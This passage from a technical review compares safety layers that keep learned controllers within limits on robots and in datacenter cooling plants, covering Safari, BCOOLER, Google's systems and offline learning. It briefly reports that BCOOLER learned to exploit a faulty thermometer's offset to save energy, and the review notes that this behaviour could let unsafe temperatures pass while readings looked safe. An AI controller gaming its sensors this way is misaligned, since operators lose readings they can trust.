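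Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot at 50 cycles a second without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera and avoided them even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, including 30 cm steps that made a policy without the barrier training stumble. Yang and colleagues report no trial counts or success rates for the hardware. Training for the stairs also changed the reward for lifting the feet and penalized foot forces, so the barrier terms may not explain the whole difference.

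In simulation, a drone policy trained with the filter and a penalty weight of $\alpha=1$ had a return of 214.1 with the filter but only 31.2 without it. With $\alpha=10$, the average return was 210.7 in both cases, although results varied far more without the filter. A strong penalty can thus preserve average performance after the filter is removed, but every policy then broke limits.

Yang and colleagues argue that noisy estimates of the robot's state make a filter hard to use on a real humanoid. Several of the same researchers did use one on the same type of robot in *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025). They added a barrier layer to a learned walking controller and used recordings from the real robot to model how it deviates from its expected motion. The layer uses this model to limit the probability of a safety violation, and the robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using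 its own sensors.

None of these studies tested the same policy, trained with a filter, on hardware both with and without that filter. The simulation results support keeping the filter wherever the robot can run it fast enough. Where the robot can't, it is essential to penalise the policy during training for actions the filter has to correct.

### Contact, perception and rare failures

In most of the trials, the robot was meant to avoid contact. Pham and colleagues fitted a gripper to their arm but did not grasp anything with it. Walking robots can't avoid contact, and the H1's remaining violations suggest that filters are least accurate during impacts. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a more demanding case, in which a filter changes a walking policy's actions so that a Go2 jumps across a 25 cm gap and stays safe after landing. It tested each filter in 1,000 simulated episodes, with disturbing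 forces of up to 30 newtons, but only demonstrated the jump on a real robot. Tasks that require force, such as pressing a part into place or lifting a person, need different limits, and success at avoiding obstacles is weak evidence that filters would work for them.

Many of the robots also had unusually good information about their surroundings. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and the Go2 that played against a person received both players' positions from external trackers. The UR5's target and obstacle carried printed markers that a camera could recognise. A filter can calculate the correct projection and still allow a collision if the robot's sensors miss the obstacle.

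*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) comes closer to ordinary conditions by computing a barrier function from live camera images. Its filter corrects velocity commands, which a separate controller then tracks. In hardware tests, a Go2 avoided collisions in a changing environment, and a G1 avoided a moving obstacle but briefly entered the zone the filter was meant to keep it out of.

The trials are too short to measure rare failures. If a robot completes ten trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The filtered Go2 had a violation in 3 of its 20 trials against the person, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The OptLayer robot ran for six hours without touching the cake, but it could still collide as often as once every two hours on average, assuming a constant rate. Showing with the same confidence that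 a robot collides less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of operation without a collision.

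## Can projection keep a simulated datacenter within its temperature limits?

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the best safety layers reduced overheating during learning by 94.5% to 99% compared with reward shaping, but didn't eliminate it. A server hall should be easier to protect than a walking robot, because the controller has 15 minutes between decisions and a short equation describes most of the air's behavior.

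### The cooling loop and its heat balance

In a chilled-water plant, three loops carry heat from the servers to the outdoors. Air-conditioning units blow cold air towards the servers, draw the hot air back in and cool it with chilled water. A pump returns the warmed water to a chiller, which passes the heat to a third loop, and a cooling tower releases that heat outside. A direct-expansion plant has only two loops, because a refrigerant cools the air directly and releases the heat outdoors.

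The learned controller chooses the supply-air temperature $T_{\text{in}}$ and the airflow $f$, in kilograms per second. If the air in the hall is well mixed, its temperature $T$ follows

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{f}{\rho V}\,(T_{\text{in}} - T) + \frac{P}{\alpha V}$$

where $V$ is the volume of the hall, $\rho$ is the density of air, $P$ is the power that the servers turn into heat, and $\alpha$ is a constant related to the heat capacity of air. The first term describes cold air replacing hall air, and the second describes the servers heating it. Once the temperature has settled, the left-hand side is zero, which gives the simplified model behind the earlier examples:

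$$T = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{\rho P}{\alpha f}$$

A hall of 1,000 m³ holds about 1,200 kg of air, so an airflow of 8 kg per second supplies that much every two and a half minutes. By this equation, the air temperature would almost settle within a 15-minute control period. The cooling equipment can take longer to reach its new setpoints.

### Linear and exact corrections

The hall's settled temperature isn't linear in the airflow, since doubling the airflow halves the rise above the supply air temperature. Suppose the servers produce enough heat that the hall settles at $T = T_{\text{in}} + 100/f$, where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the supply air temperature in °C and $f$ is the airflow in kg per second. If the policy proposes supply air at 22 °C and 8 kg per second, the hall would settle at $22 + 12.5 = 34.5$ °C, above the 32 °C limit.

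A linear correction replaces the curve with its tangent at the proposal. The sensitivities are 1 for the supply temperature and $-100/8^2 = -1.5625$ for the airflow, so the closed-form projection gives

$$\lambda = \frac{34.5 - 32}{1 + 1.5625^2} \approx 0.726, \qquad (22,\,8) - 0.726 \times (1,\,-1.5625) \approx (21.27,\ 9.14)$$

The tangent predicts exactly 32 °C for this action, but the true temperature is 32.22 °C. The exact correction must satisfy the KKT conditions for the curve itself:

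$$T_{\text{in}} = 22 - \lambda, \qquad f = 8 + \lambda\,\frac{100}{f^2}, \qquad T_{\text{in}} + \frac{100}{f} = 32$$

| Correction | Supply air | Airflow | True hall temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 °C | 8 kg/s | 34.5 °C |
| Linear | 21.27 °C | 9.14 kg/s | 32.22 °C |
| Exact | 21.05 °C | 9.13 kg/s | 32.00 °C |

The linear correction always leaves the hall warmer than intended. The curve $100/f$ bends upwards, so its tangent underestimates the temperature at every airflow except the one where they touch. The error grows with the size of the correction. If the policy proposes air at 22 °C and only 5 kg per second, the hall would settle at 42 °C, and the linear correction would only bring it down to 35 °C.

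Avoiding this error takes little computation. In the first example, taking a new tangent at the corrected action and projecting the original proposal once more gives the exact answer to two decimal places. The upward bend also makes the safe action set convex. Wang and colleagues say in the journal version of their study that existing convex-optimisation tools can't solve the problem directly. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, the earlier conference version by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, calls the same problem convex, which is correct for any positive airflow.

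### How Safari works

Safari, the method in both versions, first trains the policy to copy a conventional controller by reducing the squared difference between the policy's setpoints and those in the controller's past records. In a test without a safety layer, policies that started this way reached a stable reward after about 50 simulated days, compared with about 400 for policies that didn't. They caused no overheating for the first three days, but from the fourth day on they explored and the hall overheated. Copying a safe controller only delays overheating, so a safety layer still has to check later actions.

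The safety layer needs a model that can predict hall temperatures the old controller never allowed. Wang and colleagues first tried a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network for sequences, which used data from the last 20 control periods. When trained on random actions, including some that overheated the hall, it predicted new temperatures with an average error below 0.5 °C. It had large errors when trained only on the safe controller's records, and also did badly when trained on random actions clipped to a safer range, because neither dataset included a hot hall.

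A heat balance can extrapolate because the records only have to determine the constant $\alpha$. In the example above, a single record of a hall that settles at 30 °C with supply air at 20 °C and 10 kg per second is enough to fix the number 100. The formula then predicts 40 °C at 5 kg per second, although no such record exists. Safari has four variants that use this idea in different ways:

| Variant | Prediction | Main assumption |
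| --- | --- | --- |
| Safari-1 | Settled temperature | Air and equipment settle within 15 minutes |
| Safari-2 | Heat balance over the 15 minutes | The servers' power stays constant for the period |
| Safari-3 | The same, with the steepest recorded rise in power | Power never rises faster than in the records |
| Safari-4 | Settled temperatures at many points in the hall | The airflow simulation matches the real hall |

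Safari-1 solves the three KKT conditions. It needs the servers' power for the coming period, so it waits briefly until it can measure that power. Safari-2 and Safari-3 search a grid of setpoints for the closest one they predict to be safe. The search takes Safari-2 at most 0.2 seconds.

Safari-2 compares the limit with the average temperature over the period, to allow for setpoints that take effect late. Because this average includes the starting temperature, the check is stricter when the hall starts hot and more lenient when it starts cool. Suppose a hall with the 2.5-minute turnover starts at 28 °C and is heading for 32.5 °C. Its average over 15 minutes is about 31.8 °C, so the layer would allow the action even though the hall ends the period above the 32 °C limit. This may explain some of Safari-2's remaining violations.

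### Violations during learning

Wang and colleagues tested the first three variants in EnergyPlus, a program that simulates building energy use. The policy learned for 50 simulated days and then ran unchanged for a year. The comparison included reward shaping, linear projection and a fallback controller that switched to the coldest air and the highest airflow after each unsafe reading.

The table gives each method's number of violations relative to reward shaping, calculated from the published ratios. The excess is the upper quartile, so three quarters of the violations were smaller.

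| Method | Chilled water: violations | Chilled water: excess | Direct expansion: violations | Direct expansion: excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | 100% | 14.5 °C | 100% | 9.1 °C |
| Fallback controller | about 70% | 7.6 °C | about 65% | 8.0 °C |
| Linear projection | about 100% | 2.3 °C | about 110% | 2.7 °C |
| Safari-1 | about 90% | 1.48 °C | about 140% | 2.4 °C |
| Safari-2 | 1% | 0.81 °C | 5.5% | 0.99 °C |

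Linear projection hardly changed how often the hall overheated, but it greatly reduced how far the temperature exceeded the limit. That can matter because a server may withstand 34 °C but not 46 °C. With chilled water, Safari-2 had five violations in 50 days, compared with about 500 for reward shaping.

Safari-1 corrects exactly for the nonlinearity in the heat balance but still had hundreds of violations, so the nonlinearity can't have been the main problem. Violations fell sharply with Safari-2, which follows the temperature through the control period instead of assuming that the system has settled. That assumption was even less accurate for direct expansion, where Safari-1 had more violations than reward shaping.

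The linear layer also had a weakness unrelated to the curve. According to the published formula, it used absolute setpoints without a drift term, which can make it badly underestimate the effect of changing a setpoint. A fairer test would have used a linear model with changes in setpoint as inputs, a drift term, or both.

Safari-4 offers some evidence that a better linear model would have done well. One of its two forms, Safari-4.1, predicts temperatures as a linear function of setpoints and server load, with a constant term. Its average error was 0.54 °C, and three quarters of its violations exceeded the limit by less than 1 °C. The evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues tested Safari-4.1 in a different simulated hall with a different limit.

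### Power savings

Savings in the datacenter's total power varied with the configuration:

| Simulated datacenter | Variant | Power saved | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chilled water, Singapore | Safari-2 | 26.4% | 5 in 50 days |
| Chilled water, Chicago | Safari-2 | 22.7% | Not given separately |
| Direct expansion, Singapore | Safari-2 | 26.5% | 5.5% of those with reward shaping |
| Recorded server load | Safari-3 | 25.7% | 18, compared with 3,446 for reward shaping |
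| Two halls, one shared policy | Safari-1 and Safari-2 | 18–19% | With Safari-2, half were below 1 °C in each hall |
| Uneven temperatures | Safari-4 | about 14% | Few |

The learned policy saved this power, and the safety layer slightly reduced the saving. With the recorded server load, the conventional controller used 110.7 kW, a policy with reward shaping and no safety layer used 79.5 kW, Safari-2 used 81.3 kW and Safari-3 used 82.2 kW. Safari-3 used about 3% more power than the unprotected policy, a small increase for avoiding more than 99% of the violations.

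An operator should probably expect smaller savings than the comparison with the conventional controller suggests. In the tests with a single well-mixed hall, that controller only adjusted the supply-air temperature to hold the hall at its target temperature, without optimizing energy use. In an earlier test without the layer, the learned policy also reduced the servers' own power by more than 20%, because it supplied colder air and the fans inside the servers turned more slowly. The result therefore depends heavily on how the simulator models server fans.

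*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control in case studies based on a real datacenter cooling system. It also cites an earlier study of a tropical facility, where a learned controller saved 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load.

Safari also achieved its savings without running the hall hot. In the main single-hall tests, the reward favoured a temperature of 21 °C, 11 °C below the limit, so the best action lay well inside the safe action set. The layer mainly had to stop large mistakes during exploration. A plant that saves money by operating near its limit would need much more accurate predictions, and its layer would intervene even after learning.

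### Training through the projection

Safari corrects actions without passing gradients through the correction, unlike PROF, the method for controlling energy use in buildings that introduced the per-sample loss. PROF, described in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021), projects a plan for several steps ahead onto a set of plans that an approximate model predicts to be safe, given a forecast of outside influences such as the weather. The approximate model only defines the limits, and the policy learns from the responses of the more detailed system.

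For a heated building, they approximated the temperature with a locally linear model, which gives the safe set flat sides. The policy used 10% and 4% less energy than the best learned controllers from two earlier studies. It mostly kept the temperature within the comfort band, but failed to do so when the heating reached its maximum or minimum output.

Chen and colleagues also tested PROF on a simulated power grid, where it set the output of solar inverters once a second. It kept the voltage within limits in every one of more than half a million steps, even though the neural network started with random weights. A conventional control strategy exceeded the upper voltage limit 22% of the time. They acknowledge that their safe set was conservative, so some of this reliability came from wasting solar power.

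Their tests also showed that passing gradients through the projection helped the policy learn, whereas Kasaura and colleagues found no clear benefit on robots. PROF requires only a convex safe set, not the linear model that Wang and colleagues argue makes it a poor fit for datacenters. The settled heat balance gives a convex safe set, so a designer could put that formula directly into a differentiable projection, although neither study tried this.

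### A cap on power instead of temperature

*District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) applies a safety layer to a model of a district cooling system in Hengqin, China, which pipes chilled water from one plant to 12 buildings. When the grid runs short of electricity, the operator asks the plant to keep its power below a cap for a short time. The policy adjusts the water flow to each building, and the layer enforces the cap. Room temperature appears only in the reward, so the layer does not enforce a limit on it.

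The power depends on the flows $m_i$ to the buildings:

$$P = \Theta \sum_i m_i, \qquad \Theta = \frac{c\,(T_{\text{return}} - T_{\text{supply}})}{\text{COP}}$$

Here $c$ is the heat capacity of water and COP is the amount of heat the chillers remove per unit of electricity. The plant can measure the water temperatures, so $\Theta$ is known and the power is linear in the flows. The layer doesn't need to predict how warm a room will become.

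The correction isn't a projection to the nearest action. If $\Delta m_i$ is the proposed change in flow, the layer executes

$$\Delta m_i + \mu\,\Delta m_i + \nu\, m_i, \qquad \mu,\,\nu \le 0$$

and chooses the largest $\mu + \nu$ that satisfies the cap. It only has to find two numbers, however many buildings there are. (The printed power constraint leaves out the flow already running and the proposed change, apparently by mistake.)

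Suppose two buildings receive 100 and 50 kg per second, the policy proposes changes of +10 and −5, and the total is capped at 140. The proposed flows of 110 and 45 exceed the cap by 15. The layer would set $\nu = -0.1$ and $\mu = 0$, which gives flows of 100 and 40. The nearest safe action would take 7.5 from each building and give 102.5 and 37.5. Yu and colleagues chose a rule that preserves the buildings' relative shares because they expected the policy to learn more easily from it.

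In the main simulation, the layer kept power below the 60 MW cap throughout 2,500 training episodes. A policy trained with a penalty instead of the layer at times exceeded the cap by more than 40 MW. The policy with the layer also converged in about half as many episodes. It reached a higher final reward, but this is weaker evidence for the layer because the other policy's reward included the penalty.

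In a 15-minute test after training, the policy with the layer kept every building within 0.93 °C of its target temperature. The largest deviation was 1.18 °C with the penalty and 1.57 °C with a conventional controller. But the average deviation was slightly higher with the layer, at 0.85 °C compared with 0.80 and 0.75 °C for the other two, so the layer mainly spread the discomfort more evenly across buildings.

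The layer failed to meet caps below 45 MW because the valves' minimum flows left the safe action set empty. The power figures are puzzling because the simulated demand peaks at 96 MW, but the stated cooling capacity of 144 MW would draw only about 26 MW of electricity at a COP of 5.5.

The lack of violations during training is still plausible, because the simulator calculates power from nearly the same equation as the layer. Temperature is much harder to limit because it depends on future heat loads and responds with a delay. A power cap and a temperature limit could also conflict, since on a hot day with busy servers, staying below 32 °C might take more cooling power than the cap allows.

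### Other ways to enforce the limits

In some recent simulations, the program chooses among safe actions instead of correcting an unsafe one. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses a year of records to estimate how much would have been saved by small changes in supply temperature and in the flow through parts of the cooling loop. For each 10-minute interval, a program searches a grid of permitted changes for the one with the lowest predicted power.

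With physical limits alone, the estimated saving for 2023 was 126.8 MWh, worth about $7,600. Additional filters, which removed changes that a cautious reviewer might reject, cut the estimate by almost nine tenths, to 13.4 MWh. The calculation holds the server load fixed and covers only one step ahead, so it doesn't show how the hall would respond to a series of such changes.

*DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for assigning computing jobs to datacenters, includes a predictive controller with hard limits on temperature and capacity. The controller can send a job to another site when one is getting too warm, which a safety layer for cooling setpoints can't do.

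Wang and colleagues simulated only air-cooled halls, but a similar heat balance applies to liquid cooling. Water absorbs 4.2 kJ per kilogram for each degree, so a rack producing 42 kW of heat warms a flow of 1 kg per second by 10 °C, and half that flow by 20 °C. A safety layer for water temperature could therefore use the same kind of exact correction, with water flow in place of airflow. Limiting chip temperature would also require a model of how heat passes from the chips to the water.

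### What the simulators leave out

The simulations favour Safari's predictions because EnergyPlus uses the same heat balance for the hall as the layer does. The remaining errors come mainly from the cooling equipment and changes in server load. A real hall also stores heat in its walls and racks, and its air doesn't mix perfectly. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that a controller that satisfies its limits in theory may break them in deployment because simulators differ from real systems.

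Wang and colleagues tested only one of these omissions, *uneven temperatures*. For Safari-4, they simulated the airflow through a hall with 299 servers and one air-conditioning unit. They limited the air leaving the servers to at most 20 °C warmer than the supply air. They compressed 96 detailed simulations into a fast model and used it in the safety layer. The linear form occasionally exceeded the limit, while a form with a small neural network almost always stayed within it.

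This is useful evidence, but the hall was a relatively easy case. Panels kept hot and cold air apart, and the tests ran on the same detailed simulator used to train the fast model. If staff move racks or change the airflow, the model may need new simulations. The largest error at any one server matters more than the average error of about 0.5 °C, because that server may shut down.

*Sensor faults* in the power meter would directly affect Safari-1's check, but those in the thermometer wouldn't, because its prediction doesn't use the measured hall temperature. If the meter in the worked example read 10% below the true power, the layer would still choose supply air at 21.05 °C and 9.13 kg per second, but the hall would settle at about 33.2 °C. Comparing each prediction with the next temperature reading would reveal such an error if the thermometer works.

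*Equipment failure* can be much worse, because the layer assumes that the cooling units deliver what it commands. If the fans in the same example suddenly delivered half the airflow, the hall would warm toward 43 °C. With 1,200 kg of air and no other heat storage, it would pass 35 °C after about 90 seconds. The layer might not act for another 13 minutes, and the failed fans might not respond when it did. Walls and equipment would slow the warming, but the control period would still be too long for an emergency.

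*Sudden computing load* is the hardest condition for the layer to forecast. Safari-3 assumes that power won't rise faster than it did in its records. In the test, those records covered four days at a datacenter with 4,000 servers, and Wang and colleagues then repeated the load from the following two days. An AI training job that starts on many servers at once could raise power faster than anything in such records, particularly in a hall that had previously run other work.

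In the worked example, a 20% jump in server power would raise the hall from 32 to 34.2 °C. To prepare for it, the layer would have to keep the supply air about 2.2 °C colder at all times or receive a warning from the job scheduler. The scheduler could also start the job gradually, giving the cooling equipment time to respond.

Wang and colleagues accept that random changes in load make it difficult to guarantee that the hall never overheats, and they suggest a backup outside the safety layer. Many datacenters have standby air-conditioning units. A monitor could check the temperature every second and direct cold air from a standby unit into the hot zone when that zone nears the limit. The standby unit would rarely run and would use little energy, because the safety layer would prevent most dangerous situations. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review,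 likewise concludes from work on power grids that a projection layer provides no hard guarantee without a fallback.

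## How do cooling plants in operation constrain learned controllers?

Some learned controllers that have run real cooling plants remove unsafe actions from a list before choosing one. Others keep fans and valves within fixed ranges or learn only from past operation. In several plants, a conventional controller can take over at any time. No public document found so far shows a datacenter running under a safety layer that uses predicted temperatures to project each action.

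A live test of projection may still exist. Zhang and colleagues cite one paper on "post-posed shielding", which corrects actions after the policy chooses them, and another on "safe real-world learning" in datacenters.

### Choosing from a list of actions

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a live system. Researchers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier, tested a controller called BCOOLER in two commercial facilities. Neither was a datacenter, but the core of the algorithm is similar to the one that cools Google's datacenters.

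BCOOLER adjusts a chiller plant every five minutes. It makes 12 decisions, including water temperatures, water flow and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. The reward is the negative of the plant's energy use.

Trane and the facility managers helped write 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. BCOOLER can directly check a limit on an action, such as a maximum setpoint for a chiller. To check a limit on a sensor reading, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), it must predict the reading. It uses an ensemble of ten neural networks, which predict energy use and the highest or lowest value each limited sensor will reach in the next 15 minutes. Predicting the extreme avoids the weakness of Safari-2's check on the average temperature.

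At each decision, BCOOLER generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the limits on actions. Most are close to the current settings, for fine adjustments, and a few are farther away. It then keeps only the candidates that satisfy

$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

for every upper limit $u$ on a sensor. Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is 1. A candidate therefore needs a larger margin when the networks disagree. In the receding-horizon safety layer for the Go2 robot, by contrast, greater uncertainty weakened the correction.

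BCOOLER usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and its standard deviation. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, drawing a candidate at random with higher odds for those with low predicted energy use or high uncertainty. The filter applies to these exploratory actions too. If the filter removes every candidate, the plant's existing rule-based controller takes over.

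### How filtering differs from projection

In the earlier server-hall example, the hall settles at the supply-air temperature plus 100 divided by the airflow, and it must stay at or below 32 °C. Suppose a filter has to choose among four settings, with invented figures for uncertainty and power:

| Supply air and airflow | Predicted temperature | Standard deviation | Predicted power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
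| 22 °C, 8 kg/s | 34.5 °C | 0.3 °C | 20 kW | Removed |
| 18 °C, 7.5 kg/s | 31.3 °C | 0.9 °C | 24 kW | Removed |
| 19 °C, 8.5 kg/s | 30.8 °C | 0.4 °C | 26 kW | Chosen |
| 21 °C, 10 kg/s | 31.0 °C | 0.4 °C | 29 kW | Kept |

The second setting fails because its prediction plus one standard deviation is 32.2 °C. Of the two that pass, the filter chooses the one that uses less power. It does not consider distance from a proposed action, so it would make the same choice even if a policy had proposed 22 °C and 8 kg per second, which is closer to the setting in the last row. This follows the rule that Gros and colleagues recommend for Q-learning, which is to choose the safe action with the best predicted value.

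Filtering also avoids action aliasing. BCOOLER has no policy network, so it has no proposed action to correct and no policy gradient that could be lost during backpropagation through a projection.

A filter can handle choices where "nearest" means little, such as running one chiller or two. It can also handle limits of any shape, because it only tests whether each candidate meets them. For example, one of BCOOLER's temperature limits was a nested formula of minimums and maximums over several measurements and values set by the facility manager. Luo and colleagues chose a search partly because they found it hard to build a policy network whose outputs would satisfy all the limits.

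The disadvantage is that a list covers only some of the possible actions. With four values for each continuous setting, BCOOLER would have about 10 million combinations to check before applying any limits. A list of 100,000 spread evenly over 12 decisions would include only about 2.6 values for each. A filter can therefore reject every candidate even though a safe action exists between two entries, which a projection solver would find. The search also takes time, and BCOOLER has up to a minute for each decision, far longer than a robot arm's controller would have.

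### When predictions ignore the action

Filtering and projection both rely on the model's predictions, but in BCOOLER's early models these often didn't depend on the action at all. The training data came from the existing controller, which follows fixed rules, so many settings hardly ever changed, and the networks could predict the records well from the state of the plant alone. If a model's predictions don't depend on the action, it predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so a filter would either keep them all or remove them all.

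A low prediction error didn't rule out the flaw, and it was also a poor guide to how well the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues worked. Luo and colleagues therefore tested how the model responded to one change at a time. For example, they raised or lowered a chiller's setpoint by 0.5 °F in the model and compared the change in predicted energy use with the change they expected from engineering knowledge and past data. They used the average error over many such tests as their main criterion for deploying a new model.

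They improved the response by using only 50 of the 176 available measurements and choosing different inputs for different predictions. Some effects were still missing, such as the energy used by extra condenser-water pumps. They then trained only on data that BCOOLER had produced while running the plant, although the existing controller had produced about ten times as much. BCOOLER retrained every day on the data collected so far, so it was learning on the real plant throughout the trial.

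The model also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for some decisions. To protect the chillers, the plant must not switch them on and off more than once every two hours. A controller that checks only the next 15 minutes could turn off a chiller that the building will need an hour later. Luo and colleagues left the number of chillers to hand-written rules and let the learned model make the other decisions.

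### The two building trials

One facility was a university whose chiller plant cooled several buildings. The other contained shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, while the weather changed between warm and cool periods.

BCOOLER and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover so one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's result. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads and weighted the differences by how often those conditions occurred.

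BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This is fairly strong evidence of a saving, because both controllers ran the same equipment in similar conditions, and the engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trial. The saving over a whole year could be different, because neither trial covered a full summer and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near its maximum and there is little left to optimise.

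The building managers accepted small violations of the sensor limits. BCOOLER met the limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct those limits.

Other limits contradicted each other and several times left no candidate action. When the team found that the existing controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER's limits ruled out, it relaxed some of the limits. The facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely. A projection layer would need the same list of limits and would fail in the same way if two of them conflicted.

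A faulty thermometer inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the main pipe and saved energy without breaking the limit. But if the main thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm while every reading looked safe.

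The existing controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to switch BCOOLER on. The plant returned to the existing controller automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no action. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off at any time, and only Trane could switch it back on.

The building's own control system checked every command and could change it before it reached the equipment. This check was the closest thing to a safety layer in these trials, but Luo and colleagues don't describe how the system calculated its changes, so it is unclear whether it chose the nearest safe action. They also couldn't measure how much each safeguard contributed, because the trials were too short to test the controller without each one.

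### Google's datacenters

Google first used a learned system to recommend cooling settings to its staff. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), datacenter managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling of several datacenters directly. The operators had asked for it because carrying out the recommendations took too much work.

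Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, checks the rest against a list of safety limits written by the operators, and selects the action with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system in the datacenter then checks the selected action against its own limits before carrying it out.

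The local check is valuable because it doesn't depend on the neural networks being right. If a wrong prediction leads to a setpoint outside the plant's permitted range, the local system can still detect it. However, it may not detect a setpoint that is within the range but too warm for the servers' current load.

Google also monitors the plant continuously. If the system breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a "neutral state". The transition is gradual to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can take over at any time, and conventional rules then run the plant. Gamble and Gao don't mention a projection, and they don't report how often the system broke a limit or had to hand over control.

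They report an average energy saving of around 30%, up from 12% when autonomous control began nine months earlier. The saving is measured in electricity used per unit of cooling, compared with the plants' performance before AI control. This comparison is weaker than the alternating days of the BCOOLER trials, because weather, load or equipment may have changed in the meantime. The two results therefore don't show that the method works better in datacenters than in other buildings. Google had also restricted the system to a narrow operating range, accepting a smaller saving in return for safety.

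Gamble and Gao never call their system reinforcement learning. The evidence that it was is that Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER as reinforcement learning and say the two systems have similar core algorithms. Compared with the Google datacenter system, BCOOLER controls more equipment and has more limits, and the cooling demand in its buildings is less stable.

### Restricted exploration on a server floor

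In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe a separate Google project that controlled the air on a server floor by adjusting the fan speed and water valve of dozens of air-handling units every 30 seconds. They call the method model-based reinforcement learning, but it plans ahead with a linear model fitted to data from the floor, as a conventional predictive controller does, and has no policy network or critic.

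To collect varied data, the controller changed every fan and valve at random for about three hours. Each setting $u$ followed

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \text{ drawn evenly from } [-\Delta,\ \Delta]$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and $\Delta$ limited the size of each change to protect the hardware. For example, if a fan runs at 78% of full speed and $u_{\max}$ is 80%, a random increase of 5 points takes it only to 80%.

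This clipping is an action projection in the narrow sense, like the torque clamp on a robot arm, but its fixed range can't tighten when the datacenter floor gets hotter. It also limits each setting separately, so it allows every fan to run at its minimum at once, even though each may have done so safely only while others ran faster. Independent random changes are unlikely to produce that combination with dozens of units.

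After exploration, the controller repeatedly planned several steps ahead and carried out only the first one. The limits on fans and valves stayed in force. Temperature and air pressure had no hard limits in the plan, and deviations from their setpoints only added to its cost:

$$\sum_{\text{sensors}} q\,(x - x_{\text{target}})^2 + \sum_{\text{controls}} r\,(u - u_{\min})^2$$

The weights $q$ and $r$ set the balance between keeping temperatures close to their targets and using little power and water. A large $q$ penalizes overheating heavily, but the planner's chosen actions could still allow some overheating to save energy. In tests of about a day, temperatures and pressures stayed close to their targets most of the time. Lazic and colleagues describe the control as safe but do not report the number of violations.

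The exploration was worth the risk in these tests. A model trained on a week of records from the existing controllers had 56 times as much data as the model trained on exploratory data, but its operating cost was 7% higher in comparable conditions. The operating cost was 27% higher with a model trained on three hours of data without deliberate exploration.

The new controller cut the dollar cost of cooling the server floor by 6% compared with the existing controllers when it regulated the same quantities, and by about 9% when it directly regulated the temperature of the air in front of the servers. The existing controllers were cheaper when the chilled water was cold and the load was low. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer tests, since they compared about a day of the new control with a week of the old.

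### Learning only from records

A third approach, *offline reinforcement learning*, trains a policy on existing records, so a partly trained policy never has to explore on the plant. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* used this approach in a commercial datacenter in China. Between January and December 2024, the policy set the fans and valves of up to 11 cooling units in each of two server rooms.

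Over 2,000 hours of experiments (about 83 days), the policy saved 14–21% of the cooling system's energy and violated no safety or operating limits. This is the best safety record among the live systems described here. However, assuming a constant violation rate, 2,000 hours without a violation is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with as many as one every four weeks.

The temperature limit enters training through the reward. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in their air, the reward falls in proportion to

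$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T - T_{\max}}\big)$$

The value is 0.13 at 2 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at 2 °C above it. This kind of reward shaping, where the penalty starts before the temperature reaches the limit, failed to prevent violations in the experiments of Dalal and colleagues. But here the program learns from records, so it doesn't have to overheat the servers to learn what to avoid. Even records without any violations show which actions bring the room closer to the limit.

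An offline method has a different weakness. Its critic may overestimate the value of actions that the records don't contain, and the policy would then choose them. The training objective therefore subtracts two further terms:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lVert \pi(s) - a\rVert^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))\Big]$$

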